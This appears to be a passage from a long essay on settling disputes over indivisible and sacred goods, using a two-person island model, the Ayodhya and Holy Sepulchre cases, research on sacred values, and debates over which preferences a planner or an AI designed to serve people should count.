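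Powell and Hassner disagree less than they seem. A lottery divides the chances of getting a shrine and leaves the shrine whole, so it avoids the problem Hassner describes. But Powell's calculation assumes that the parties care only about who ends up with the prize and how much harm fighting does. Believers who think it shameful to gamble with a shrine would value the lottery less than its odds suggest, and might prefer to fight.

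### Four procedures for one island

Suppose Bo and Cy each value sole custody of the island at 6, shared custody at 1, and no custody at 0. These values reflect the gambles each would accept, so each considers sharing for certain as good as a one-in-six chance of sole custody. The values already include any dislike of risk.

| Procedure | Value to Bo | Value to Cy |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing by time or part | 1 | 1 |
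| Fair lottery | 3 in expectation | 3 in expectation |
| Auction that Bo wins | 6 minus what Bo pays | 0 plus any payment Cy receives |
| Award to Bo, with a substitute for Cy | 6 | 0 plus the value of the substitute |

**Sharing** can mean dividing the ground, taking turns or dividing the rights. Breger (2021) describes how sovereignty over the Temple Mount in Jerusalem could be split into "baskets" such as administration, access, prayer and security. Bo might manage the harbour and farmland while Cy looked after the graves. This would work well if each mainly wanted certain rights. But Breger notes that many Jews and Arabs feel they have to show who is in charge of the Temple Mount, and no division of duties lets both sides show that they are. Sharing is worth so little to Bo and Cy because each wants to be the only custodian.

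A fair lottery gives each of them ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3 in expectation. Both prefer this to sharing, so the Pareto principle favours the lottery before the draw. If sharing were worth 4 to each, both would prefer to share. Even if the lottery succeeds, some conflict remains because one of them still goes without the island.

An **auction** gives the island to whoever will give up more for it, and the payment can go to the loser. In an ordinary economy, this has an advantage over a lottery because it takes account of how much each party wants the prize. Under abundance, though, the bidders would not miss any money or goods they gave up. Bo and Cy could instead bid years of their own work or other things that nobody can reproduce, but the winner might then be the one who happened to own something the other wanted.

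An **award with a substitute** needs a judge to choose who gets the island, perhaps based on who lived there first. It works if the loser values the substitute. Cy wouldn't value a replica of the island, but might accept sole custody of another place with a family connection, if there is one.

A government can also close a disputed site to some people or to everyone. Perez says this restricts religious freedom but can be justified where there is a serious risk to public order. If neither Bo nor Cy could have any part of the island, each would get 0 and would rather share it.

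### Why the loser may refuse the result

Suppose Bo and Cy agree to a fair lottery and Bo wins. Before the draw, Cy preferred the lottery to sharing. Now accepting the result leaves Cy with 0, while sharing would be worth 1 and another draw would be worth 3. Cy's values and beliefs about the island haven't changed, but the chance of winning that made the agreement worthwhile is gone.

Cy could also try to take the island by force. Suppose a fight gives each side an even chance of sole custody and lowers each side's payoff by *c*, so that each side's expected payoff from fighting is 3 − *c*. If both are selfish enough to break an agreement whenever they expect to do better by fighting, the size of *c* determines which agreements last.

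| Cost of fighting to each | Value of fighting to each | Would the lottery's loser accept the result? | Would both keep sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No | No |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| 4 | −1 | Yes | Yes |

In every row, both parties would prefer a lottery whose result they could rely on, because it would give each of them more on average than sharing. When fighting costs 2.5, however, the loser of a lottery would fight, because fighting is worth 0.5 and accepting the result is worth 0. Parties who share each have 1 and would rather keep it than fight. If they foresee this, they will share, because a lottery followed by a fight is worth only 0.5 to each.

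A court backed by police can punish refusal severely enough that the parties accept the lottery's result. Neighbours can have the same effect if they would never again trust someone who broke such an agreement. Enforcement is still needed when the parties use a formal rule for choosing a bargain, such as the Nash solution, because they have to keep to the bargain afterwards. Abundance could make this harder, since people who can easily replace ships and buildings lose less by fighting, though the risk to life may still deter them.

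Possession can also change the odds of winning a fight. Once Bo holds the island, Bo can fortify it, so Cy has a reason to attack before the fortifications are finished. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even when both sides know everything relevant, because the side about to become stronger cannot reliably promise not to use that power later. Taking turns has the same problem, since the first to hold the island may refuse to leave.

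### Ayodhya: from division to award

Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born at a site in Ayodhya, in northern India. A mosque, the Babri Masjid, stood on the site from the sixteenth century until a Hindu mob destroyed it on 6 December 1992. According to Hassner, Ayodhya draws more than a million pilgrims a year.

On 30 September 2010, the Allahabad High Court ordered the 2.77 acres of disputed land divided equally, The Leaflet reports. The Supreme Court Observer's *Pronouncement of Judgment* lists the three recipients as the Sunni Waqf Board, which represented Muslims; the Nirmohi Akhara, a Hindu religious order; and Shri Ram Virajman, the god himself, whom Indian law treats as a party able to own property. All three appealed in 2011.

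The Supreme Court replaced the division on 9 November 2019 in a unanimous judgment by five judges. The court awarded the god the whole 2.77 acres and gave the central government three months to plan a trust that would hold the land. The Muslim side was to receive five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya for a mosque (Rai, 2019, *The Ayodhya Dispute in India*).

The judges found that the High Court had no legal basis for dividing the disputed site. They also objected on practical grounds, in a passage the news site BOOM quotes, that the site measured only 1,500 square yards and that dividing it would not serve either side's interests or "secure a lasting sense of peace and tranquillity". On ownership, they found that Hindus had clearly possessed the outer courtyard, and that Muslims had never abandoned worship at the mosque but had not shown that they alone used it.

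The 2019 judgment awarded the disputed site to one side and gave Muslims a larger plot elsewhere. The extra space matters only to people who want room for a mosque, and the new plot could not replace that particular mosque for anyone attached to it. Muslims also had a grievance that land elsewhere did not address, because a mob had torn down their mosque and the other side had then received the ground. The judgment could take effect without Muslims agreeing that it was fair because the state could enforce the court's decision on both sides, whereas two countries disputing a shrine would have no such court.

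### The Church of the Holy Sepulchre: sharing under fixed rules

Six Christian communities share the church in Jerusalem that many Christians believe contains the tomb of Jesus. According to the University of Haifa, the Greek Orthodox, Roman Catholics and Armenians possess parts of the building, while the Copts, Ethiopians and Syrian Orthodox may use it but own none of it.

Before the present rules existed, rival churches competed for the favour of the Ottoman sultans who ruled Jerusalem. According to Christianity Today (2008), parts of the site had changed hands half a dozen times by 1637, each time going to the highest bidder. *The Status Quo in the Holy Places*, a memorandum from the period of British rule, also reports six changes, between the Orthodox and the Catholics, but attributes them to the whim of Sultan Murad IV. In both accounts, the winner could not rely on keeping what it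 had gained, so this history is poor evidence against auctions with final sales.

The Greek Orthodox took the leading position from the Catholics in 1757, according to the University of Haifa. France later pressed the sultan to restore the Catholics, and Russia supported the Orthodox. In 1852 the sultan confirmed the existing division, which became known as the Status Quo. It fixes who controls each part of the church and when each community holds its services. IRFWP reports that the times and places of the dozens of daily services have not changed in more than a century.

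The rules make even small changes difficult. A ladder has apparently stood below an upper window since at least 1728, though nobody uses it. A Franciscan quoted in Catholic World Report's *What is the ‘Status Quo’ that governs some of Jerusalem’s holiest sites?* says the ladder belongs to the Armenians, and that the three main churches could move it if they all agreed. The University of Haifa says all six communities must consent to repairs to common areas.

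Perez observes that freezing an arrangement this way gives stability without addressing whether the shares are fair. The three smaller communities have the most reason to complain, because they lack possession and the rules keep it that way. The arrangement hasn't always kept the peace, either. Parallel Histories' *The Status Quo* shows Greek Orthodox and Armenian priests fighting in 2008. Still, the division has lasted through Ottoman, British, Jordanian and Israeli rule. One likely reason is that every community already has something to lose, as Bo and Cy would if they shared the island. Fixed rules also make it easy to see when somebody tries to take more.

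The churches can cooperate on a change that doesn't affect any church's share. The three main churches agreed to a $3.4 million restoration of the tomb and funded it in equal parts, with help from outside donors. According to Al-Monitor (2017), they unveiled the restored tomb on 23 March 2017, and the division of the building stayed the same.

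## Values that people refuse to trade

Bo and Cy might settle custody of the island by drawing lots or trading it for something else, but Cy will not accept any payment to let anyone disturb the burial ground.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied such refusals since the 1990s. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely or transcendentally important, so its members may not compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. Sacred values need not be religious. Racial equality is sacred to many social democrats, and personal autonomy to radical libertarians. The definition concerns what a community professes, and its members may choose differently in practice.

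A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child's life against money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one child's life against another's. In an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, 228 people read about a hospital administrator who faced one of these choices. In the tragic version, he had one liver and two dying boys who needed it. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on saving a boy or on equipment and salaries. Some readers were told that he decided quickly, and others that he thought for a long time.

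When money was at stake, Robert looked worse if he deliberated for a long time, even if he did the right thing. Readers' outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 1.5 if he saved Johnny at once and 3.4 if he saved him after long deliberation. When he had to choose between two boys, long deliberation lowered their outrage from about 4.4 to 3.2. Tetlock and colleagues explain this by saying that making the comparison at all violates some commitments. For example, someone who calculates what a friendship is worth in money has failed as a friend, whatever figure they reach.

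Both of Robert's dilemmas come from shortage, so abundance would end them, along with many other familiar taboo trade-offs. There would still be a conflict if Bo wanted to build a house on the burial ground and no other spot would do.

### Ranking by the sacred value first

In the simplest model of Cy's refusal, Cy compares outcomes by the sacred value first, and by goods only if the sacred value is equal. Economists call such rankings lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Let *s* equal 1 if the graves are undisturbed and 0 otherwise, and let *g* be Cy's quantity of goods. Cy prefers (*s*, *g*) to (*s*′, *g*′) if *s* > *s*′, or if *s* = *s*′ and *g* > *g*′.

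| Graves | Cy's goods | Cy's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 1,000 | 1st |
| Undisturbed | 10 | 2nd |
| Disturbed | 1,000,000 | 3rd |
| Disturbed | 10 | 4th |

Cy still cares about goods, and would rather have 1,000 units than 10, but no quantity of them makes up for disturbed graves.

Some negotiation experts deny that anyone could have such a ranking. Gibson, in *Making Sense of the Sacred*, quotes Leigh Thompson's argument that truly sacred values cannot exist because, by the definition of a utility function, everyone "has their price". Cy's ranking is a counterexample because it puts any two outcomes in order and never runs in a circle, yet contains no price. Finding out whether real people rank things this way requires evidence, not a definition.

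Ordinary numbers can represent this ranking. Give undisturbed graves a value of 1 and goods a value of *g*/(*g* + 1), the formula used earlier for a satiable want. Goods are then always worth less than 1, so Cy refuses any fortune offered for disturbing the graves. This differs from strictly putting the graves first only when there is risk. If the numbers also describe the gambles Cy would take, Cy would accept a 10% risk to the graves to go from 1 unit of goods to 999, because the gain of 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 exceeds the expected loss of 0.1. Someone who strictly puts the graves first would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk.

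Refusing a huge sum is therefore weaker evidence of an absolute value than refusing a tiny risk. Abundance makes the two models harder to tell apart. If Cy already has a million units, any amount of further goods would add less than 0.000001, so even under the second model Cy would refuse any risk to the graves greater than one in a million.

Ordinary numbers cannot rank outcomes for someone who refuses to trade away a sacred value that varies continuously, such as the cleanliness of a holy river. Each level of cleanliness would need its own stretch of the number line to leave room for differences in goods, and there are more levels than separate stretches.

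### Adding up values that have no price

Baron and Leshner (2000) point out in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that if a government surveys people on how much they would pay to save a forest, and one person gives the forest infinite value, the average is infinite whatever everyone else says.

Cy could dominate a planner's sum in the same way. If building on the graves is worth 5 to Bo and an infinite loss to Cy, the total is infinitely negative, even if a million other people would also gain 5 each. Cy decides the matter alone, and so could anyone else who claimed to hold a sacred value.

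Suppose Bo's religion requires a shrine on that spot, so Bo's gain is infinite too. The total is then infinity minus infinity, which has no definite value. Calling it zero would not help, because the losses of a thousand people who object to the shrine would add up to the same infinity as the loss of one.

Giving the graves a finite weight lets the planner reach a decision but misrepresents what Cy wants. If the planner counts their loss as 1,000, gains of 5 each to 201 other people outweigh it. The planner would also conclude that goods worth 1,001 more than compensate Cy for the loss, although Cy would refuse them. Capping the value of goods, as the satiable formula does, would correctly predict Cy's refusals, but enough small gains to other people could still outweigh the loss of the graves.

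The planner could instead apply the first-then-second rule to society, choosing the outcome that violates the fewest people's sacred values and using ordinary wants to break ties. This rule would prevent Bo from building his house. It would also settle the shrine case, where either choice violates one person's sacred value, so everyone else's ordinary wants decide. But one person with a sacred value could still overrule a million people with strong ordinary wants, and people would have a strong incentive to describe their wants as sacred.

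### Offers of money in a real conflict

The best-known test of how people react to such offers took place in the West Bank and Gaza. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises. The researchers counted an issue as sacred to those who ruled out compromise however much it would benefit their people. Among the settlers, 46% held the land sacred. Among the students, 54% held sacred both Jerusalem and the right of return, which is the refugees' claim to go back to their former homes in what is now Israel. About four-fifths of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

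Each person judged a hypothetical peace deal. A third, chosen at random, saw only the basic compromise, another third saw it with a material benefit, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each group took part in two experiments.

| Group | Compromise by the group | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel | $1 billion a year to Palestine for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises |
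| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year to each family for 10 years | Israel gives up its claimed sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year to Israel for 100 years | Palestinians give up the right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the right of return as legitimate, without admitting refugees | Peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish right to the Land of Israel |
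| Refugees | Give up the right of return | $1 billion a year to Palestine for 100 years | Israel gives up its claimed sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | Peace and prosperity | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate |

The material benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among settlers and students who did not hold the issue sacred, but increased both among those who did. Refugees who held the right of return sacred reacted the same way. Two of the benefits were promises of peace and prosperity, which are close to what abundance would offer, and they worked no better than money.

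Symbolic concessions reduced opposition among people who held the issue sacred. Compared with the basic deal, they multiplied students' odds of intense anger and disgust by 0.518, settlers' odds of strongly supporting violence by 0.25, and refugees' odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack by 0.519. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of a group reacted in one of these ways to the basic deal, a factor of 0.518 would lower that share to about 11%, and a factor of 0.25 would lower it to about 6%.

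The concessions did not make people noticeably more confident that the deals would succeed, so higher expectations probably don't explain the change. But the evidence is uneven. Ginges and colleagues report that concessions lowered support for violence among settlers and refugees, but for students they report only lower anger. The effect on settlers' average support for violence was borderline. People who are less angry about a deal may also still reject it.

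A sacred value can be recent. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, surveyed 1,997 Iranians online, mostly men with degrees. Of the 1,418 asked about nuclear energy, 14% said Iran should not stop its programme however great the benefits. Everyone then judged a deal in which both Iran and Israel would give up their programmes. Some versions added $40 billion for Iran, and others included a threat of further sanctions if Iran refused.

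Among the 14%, adding money or threats to the deal lowered approval and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. It made no clear difference to anyone else. Suspicion does not seem to explain the result, which held after accounting for how misleading people found the offer. An earlier, smaller pilot, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues' *Emerging sacred values* (2009), also found that money backfired, but it did not separate nuclear energy from nuclear weapons.

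The other 579 people in the 2010 survey answered questions about the weapons programme. Of these, 75 (13%) held the programme sacred, but money and threats had no clear effect on them. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that the reaction was specific to energy. This is less certain than the reaction itself, because the group who held weapons sacred was small and the direct comparison between the two experiments was not statistically significant.

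A large sum of money can offend people more than a small one. *Psychology out of the Laboratory* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2005 survey about a family asking for compensation after a relative died in a suicide attack. Palestinians generally disapproved of the request, and their disapproval grew as the sum rose from 10,000 Jordanian dinars to 100,000 and then to a million.

*Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, by Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, lists further cases in which material offers backfired, including disputes over Islamic law in Indonesia and over Kashmir. According to the University of Michigan's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows*, Atran, Ginges and their colleagues have found the effect in Palestine, Israel, Iran, India, Indonesia and Afghanistan. The range is wide, but the same circle of researchers did much of the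 work, so a test by an unconnected team would add more than another test in a seventh place.

### How firm the refusals are

Sceptics call these values "pseudosacred", meaning that people profess them but abandon them when keeping them requires too much sacrifice. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off often accept it once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. For example, people became less opposed to selling human organs once they were convinced that sales would save lives, that the poor would get help buying organs, and that nobody would have to sell one out of desperation.

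*Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) argues that most research on public deference to sacred values involved low stakes, and that deference has to decline as the stakes rise because people cannot spend without limit on every sacred cause. That is convincing where budgets are limited, but under abundance anyone could spend as much as they liked on protecting a forest or a shrine. People would then give up less to hold absolute values, and more of them might do so. Two sacred causes that needed the same land would still conflict.

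Baron and Leshner tested whether people keep their absolute values when questioned about them. They asked Americans, mostly students, about actions such as cutting down an old forest or causing a species to die out. They counted a value as protected if people said no benefit could justify violating it. In one experiment, they asked people to think of exceptions to some of their answers. The share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% among those answers and hardly changed among the rest.

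Baron and Leshner also tested small risks. Under the first-then-second model, someone who holds such a value should refuse even a small risk to it. People imagined approving a new kind of wheat that was certain to bring a benefit, such as less child malnutrition, but might cause harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant. Those who had said they would accept no harm approved the wheat in about 8% of cases when the chance of harm was one in ten, and in 43% when it was one in ten million. Baron and Leshner call such values "strong opinions, weakly held".

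These results are strong evidence against treating every value that people call absolute as infinitely important to them. They don't show that people would trade away every such value. Many still refused, and Baron and Leshner recognise that some people may treat a chance of one in ten million as zero. People also give way more easily over an imaginary strain of wheat than over their own homes. Ginges and colleagues chose to study settlers and refugees for that reason, and many of those participants became more stubborn when offered more.

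But the peace deals were hypothetical too, so people in the West Bank gave up no actual money by answering an interviewer angrily. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) describes a case with real money. The Lakota Sioux, though impoverished, have refused hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills, which the US government has claimed since 1877. They say that their claim to the land is a claim to their identity as a people. This is much stronger evidence than a survey, though a group's refusal does not show that every member would refuse, and some may have hoped to recover the land itself.

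In *Do we say what we do?* (2026), Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues tried to make hypothetical answers more realistic. They had 651 people choose between organ transplant policies that differed in cost, lives saved and patients' quality of life. Some participants first read that survey answers often differ from real choices and were asked to answer as if the choice were real. The researchers' model adds up the value of each feature of a policy, then subtracts a fixed penalty if the policy costs less than an alternative but is worse for patients.

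The script reduced what people would pay to save lives, but overall it did not change what they would pay to avoid a taboo trade-off. Without the script, religious people would pay more than others to avoid one, and with it this difference disappeared. So people do seem to exaggerate some of what they profess, but their aversion to taboo trade-offs persists when they are reminded of real costs. The experiment can't identify anyone who would refuse at every price, because the model only allows a finite penalty. Smeele and colleagues suggest that future studies use models that allow for such refusals.

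Many values that people call absolute give way when those people are shown a good counterexample or a small enough risk, while others harden under pressure. A procedure would therefore be wrong to give every such value infinite weight, or to assume that everyone has a price when groups such as the Lakota do not.

### What can take the place of payment

The results on symbolic concessions are more useful to Bo than those on money, since Cy already has everything money could buy. An apology uses no resources, but only the party that did the wrong can give it, so Cy cannot get one through material abundance.

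Atran and Axelrod recommend showing respect for the other side's values and apologising for whatever one sincerely regrets. Political leaders they and their colleagues interviewed in 2006 wanted the other side to make similar statements first. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader and government spokesman, said that if Israel apologised for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state.

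Such words can be hard to say. Many Palestinians would find it as hard to recognise a Jewish right to the land as many Israelis would find it to recognise the right of return. An apology also requires believing that one did something wrong. If Bo's family once dug up some of the graves, Bo can apologise for that and may find Cy easier to deal with. If the family never touched the graves, Bo has nothing to apologise for and would have to offer something else, such as publicly acknowledging that the ground belongs to Cy's ancestors.

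Symbolic gestures may work best as a way to open other negotiations. Atran and Axelrod cite the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, who visited the Israeli parliament and the Al Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem and described the journey as a sacred mission. Egypt and Israel made peace soon afterwards, but Egypt also got back the Sinai peninsula, so it is hard to tell how much the visit contributed.

People are more willing to trade one sacred value for another than to trade it for money. Baron and Leshner asked people to choose between two government programmes they had refused to cut. In 66% of cases, people did not consider it immoral to cut either one to save the other. Most of the exceptions people thought of to their absolute values involved giving up some of a thing to save more of it, such as sacrificing some lives to save others. Cy might likewise let engineers move ten graves to save a hundred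 from the sea. Sheikh and colleagues asked 1,200 Palestinians to rank eight important values, most of which large majorities held sacred. People were able to rank them, and they put their sacred values only about half a place higher on average than the others.

In a trade of this kind, Cy might allow a small building at the edge of the burial ground, and Bo's family might give up its claim to build on a site that Cy's family reveres. Both would lose something they hold sacred, which seems to make the loss easier to bear. The trade is possible only if Bo holds something sacred that Cy cares about. It would also fail if Cy ranks the graves above everything else, because Cy would then trade only to protect the graves.

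Negotiators can also look for vagueness in a sacred value. Atran and Axelrod suggest refining such values to exclude outdated claims, and making use of their ambiguity. Cy may be sure that nobody should disturb the burial ground but less sure where it ends. If the oldest graves lie on the hill and Bo wants a strip by the shore, Cy could conclude that the strip was never part of the burial ground. If a negotiator instead only redescribes the plan to make it sound acceptable, Cy may withdraw consent on seeing what the builders do.

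### Telling a sacred value from a bargaining pose

Someone who says they will never trade something may be holding out for a better offer. Surveys such as those by Sheikh and colleagues ask people whether they would compromise on a value in extreme circumstances, and classify it as sacred if they choose the answer that rules out compromise whatever the benefits or losses. This works reasonably well when respondents have nothing to gain by lying, but people in a negotiation often have something to gain.

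Changing the offer gives better evidence. If Bo improves a material offer, someone who is bargaining should become more interested, or at least ask for a little more, while someone with a sacred value may become angrier. If Bo then replaces the offer with an apology that has no material worth, the person with a sacred value may soften, but a bargainer, who gains nothing from it, should keep holding out. These are tendencies across groups, so one person's reaction proves little. Offering money could also offend someone who sincerely holds the value and make a settlement harder.

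How a person decides may also help show whether their refusal is sincere. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, argue that sacred values can make a decision easier, because people rule the trade out without weighing it. In their experiments, how hard people found a choice did not vary with how bad they felt about it. Someone who sincerely holds such a value might therefore refuse at once and still be upset by the question, whereas someone calculating a price would need time to think. But a practised negotiator can fake both speed and anger, especially once everyone knows that mediators look for them.

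Sacrifices a person has already made for a value are harder to fake. The Lakota's refusal is persuasive because the money was real and they were poor. Under abundance, Cy would give up almost nothing by turning down money, so a mediator would have to look for sacrifices of things that remain scarce, such as the years Cy has spent tending the graves.

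## Deciding which preferences to count

A mediator who is sure that Cy is sincere still has to decide whether all of Cy's preferences should count. Suppose Ada wants to change her body, and the change is worth 4 to her and −6 to Cy on the kind of common scale that Arrow rejected. If a planner counts both preferences, the total is 4 − 6 = −2, and the planner bans the change. If the planner leaves out Cy's preference because it concerns someone else's body, the total is 4 and Ada may go ahead. Neither person's preferences change between the two calculations, so the result depends on which preferences the planner counts.

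In *Laundering preferences*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (2010) points out that a theory that judges outcomes only by how far people get what they want cannot distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from an equal benefit of indulging that person's sadism. One response is to give people rights, which rule out certain options whatever the total benefit. Goodin prefers to exclude certain preferences before anyone calculates a total, which he calls "laundering" preferences.

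The two methods can give different results. If Ada has a right to change her body, the planner can't ban the change but still counts Cy's 6 in every decision the right doesn't settle. The planner might put the clinic in the most remote place, because anything that discourages Ada pleases Cy. Leaving Cy's preference out from the start would prevent this.

### Malice, envy and external preferences

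The economist John Harsanyi wanted society to maximise a sum of people's utilities and held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person. But he made two corrections to those preferences, which Chang (2000) describes in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. He replaced people's actual preferences with those they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. He then excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if people would still have them after the first correction.

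Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences because he thought our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of spite. Malicious people remain members of the moral community, and their other preferences, such as for food, company or music, count in full.

This exclusion would cover Ada's and Bo's wish to be the most admired composer, to the extent that each enjoys the other's lower standing. It does not obviously cover Cy, who bears Ada no ill will but thinks nobody should leave the human form. If the planner excludes only malice and envy, Cy's 6 stays in the sum and the ban stands.

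The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude more preferences. He would count only personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and not external preferences, which are about what other people get. In Dworkin's example, a white applicant to a law school that excludes black people may favour the policy because it improves the applicant's own chances, which is a personal preference. The applicant may also favour it out of contempt for black people, which is an external one. Moral disapproval of other people's sexual conduct and special fondness for one's own group are also external. Under Dworkin's rule, Cy's 6 would not count, so Ada could have the change. Chang notes that Harsanyi later accepted this wider exclusion.

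Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting, because a person's chances then depend partly on how much others like or respect that person. A formula from Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, a book on how to build AI that serves people, makes the complaint exact. Russell, a computer scientist, writes one person's utility as that person's own wellbeing plus a "caring factor" times someone else's wellbeing. Suppose Ada cares only about her own wellbeing, *a*, while Bo has wellbeing *b* and a caring factor *c* towards Ada. The total is then

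*a* + (*b* + *ca*) = (1 + *c*)*a* + *b*.

If Bo is fond of Ada and *c* is 0.5, her wellbeing counts one and a half times. If Bo dislikes her and *c* is −0.5, it counts half. If three people each dislike her that much, her weight is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the planner can raise the total by making her worse off.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences is a kind of undercounting, since it denies equal concern to the people who hold them. The formula shows that Ada's weight depends on her popularity, but it doesn't settle this dispute. Someone who thinks society should satisfy as much desire as possible can answer that Ada's wellbeing and Bo's feelings are separate things, each counted once. Chang concludes that this looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided on other grounds that these preferences should not count. Dworkin himself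 later said that he meant the phrase only to summarise his argument.

### Envy and sadism in a machine's instructions

Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which they would learn mainly by watching what people do. Such a machine would learn about envy as well as hunger, so its designers would have to decide how it should treat envy. Russell uses the term "negative altruism" for preferences that put negative weight on other people's well-being, and thinks it reasonable for designers to follow Harsanyi and cautiously count such preferences less. In the slides for a talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) is blunter, with an instruction to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy.

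In the book, Russell is more hesitant to ignore pride and envy than sadism, partly because they are far more common. He repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his fields, his animals and one of his children, but said he was fairly happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. Russell adds that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem, so ignoring them could do unintended damage.

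It is also hard to see how a machine could separate envy from a lack of affection. Suppose envy makes Bo lose *e* for every unit by which Ada is better off than Bo. With wellbeing *b* for Bo and *a* for Ada, and a caring factor *c*, Bo's utility is

*b* + *ca* − *e*(*a* − *b*) = (1 + *e*)*b* + (*c* − *e*)*a*.

If *c* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.2, this comes to 1.2*b* + 0.3*a*. Bo will then make the same choices as someone with no envy and a caring factor of 0.25, because 0.3 is a quarter of 1.2. Once the machine removes envy, it should credit Bo with a caring factor of 0.5 and the other person with 0.25, but it can't tell them apart from their behaviour. It would need other evidence, such as what people say about themselves.

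Designers might try to keep ill will out of a machine's own aims as well. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests filtering out human feedback that could favour spite during training. It notes that less spiteful systems might be easier for others to exploit, but argues that this does not outweigh the benefit.

Russell also considers reducing envy itself through education and social reform, and warns that deliberately changing people's preferences on a global scale requires extreme caution. Filtering out some preferences is more modest because it leaves people as envious as they were, but that also means it doesn't end any residual conflict. Whatever the planner leaves out, Cy still minds, and Ada and Bo still both want first place.

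### What else the filter removes

Dworkin's filter excludes kind preferences as well as contemptuous ones. If Bo wants strangers on the next island to be well, the planner must ignore that preference because it is about what other people get. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng accepts this consequence, arguing that society should disregard concern for other people's welfare whether it is kind or malicious.

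There is a good reason to ignore people's affection for others when those others already count for themselves. A child thousands have seen on the news should not get better treatment than an equally sick child nobody has heard of. Ignoring affection can also protect generous people. If Bo's caring factor towards Ada is 0.5 and Ada's towards Bo is 0, a planner who counts affection gives Ada's wellbeing a weight of 1.5 and Bo's a weight of 1, so Ada gets more even though she is the more selfish of the two. Russell admits that this may look grossly unfair, but points out that Bo would not object and that the result seems natural if Ada is Bo's newborn daughter.

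Animals are a harder case because they may not count in their own right. In Russell's scheme, a machine cares about animals only because people do. He rejects giving every animal the same weight as a person, partly because Antarctic krill outnumber humans by about fifty thousand to one. If designers combined this scheme with Dworkin's filter, animals would have no weight. Under abundance, even a tiny concern for animals was supposed to end factory farming. If that concern came only from citizens and the planner filtered it out, the farms could stay open even when closing them was free. A planner who uses the wide filter therefore has to count animals directly and decide how much weight to give each kind, including krill.

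### The objection from moral conviction

Cy thinks Ada's change to a new body is wrong, not merely distasteful, much as an abolitionist thinks slavery is wrong. Both want certain things never to happen to anyone, anywhere, and would still want this however rich they became. A filter based only on the form of a preference therefore cannot count the abolitionist's and exclude Cy's.

One reply is that the case against slavery holds even without counting the abolitionist's preference. Enslaved people's wish to be free is a personal preference of the strongest kind, and it still counts if we leave out everyone who objects on behalf of others. In Ada's case no objection would remain, because the only person whose body changes wants the change. A useful way to check what an exclusion would lose is therefore to see whether the people directly affected still object. But this check gives the wrong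 answer when the victims' own preferences aren't counted, as with animals. It could also leave Cy's burial ground unprotected, since the dead have no personal preferences for a planner to count.

Dworkin's own reply is that a utilitarian cannot be neutral about a theory that contradicts utilitarianism. Utilitarianism gives everybody's preferences equal weight, whereas a Nazi wants the preferences of Jews to count for less because of who they are. Chang thinks this argument is too broad, because it would also exclude preferences based on Rawls's theory of justice, which is egalitarian but not utilitarian. It is also not strictly contradictory to think a theory false while giving weight to what its believers want, but the best policy then depends on how many people hold views that the planner considers mistaken.

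The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker suggested a narrower filter, which would exclude only preferences that deny people's equal worth. It would exclude the Nazi's preferences but not those of the follower of Rawls. But it would probably also let Cy's preferences count, since someone can believe that a way of living is immoral without believing that the people who live that way matter less.

The most convincing reply comes from the political philosopher Brian Barry, whom Chang also cites. Barry found it eccentric for a planner to treat another person's judgement about what society should do as an input to the planner's own. Cy is making a claim about right and wrong, not asking to be compensated for a loss of 6, so the proper response is to consider whether the claim is true. On this view, Cy's conviction belongs in the public argument about what the rules should be, where it might persuade everyone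 or no one, and not in the sum.

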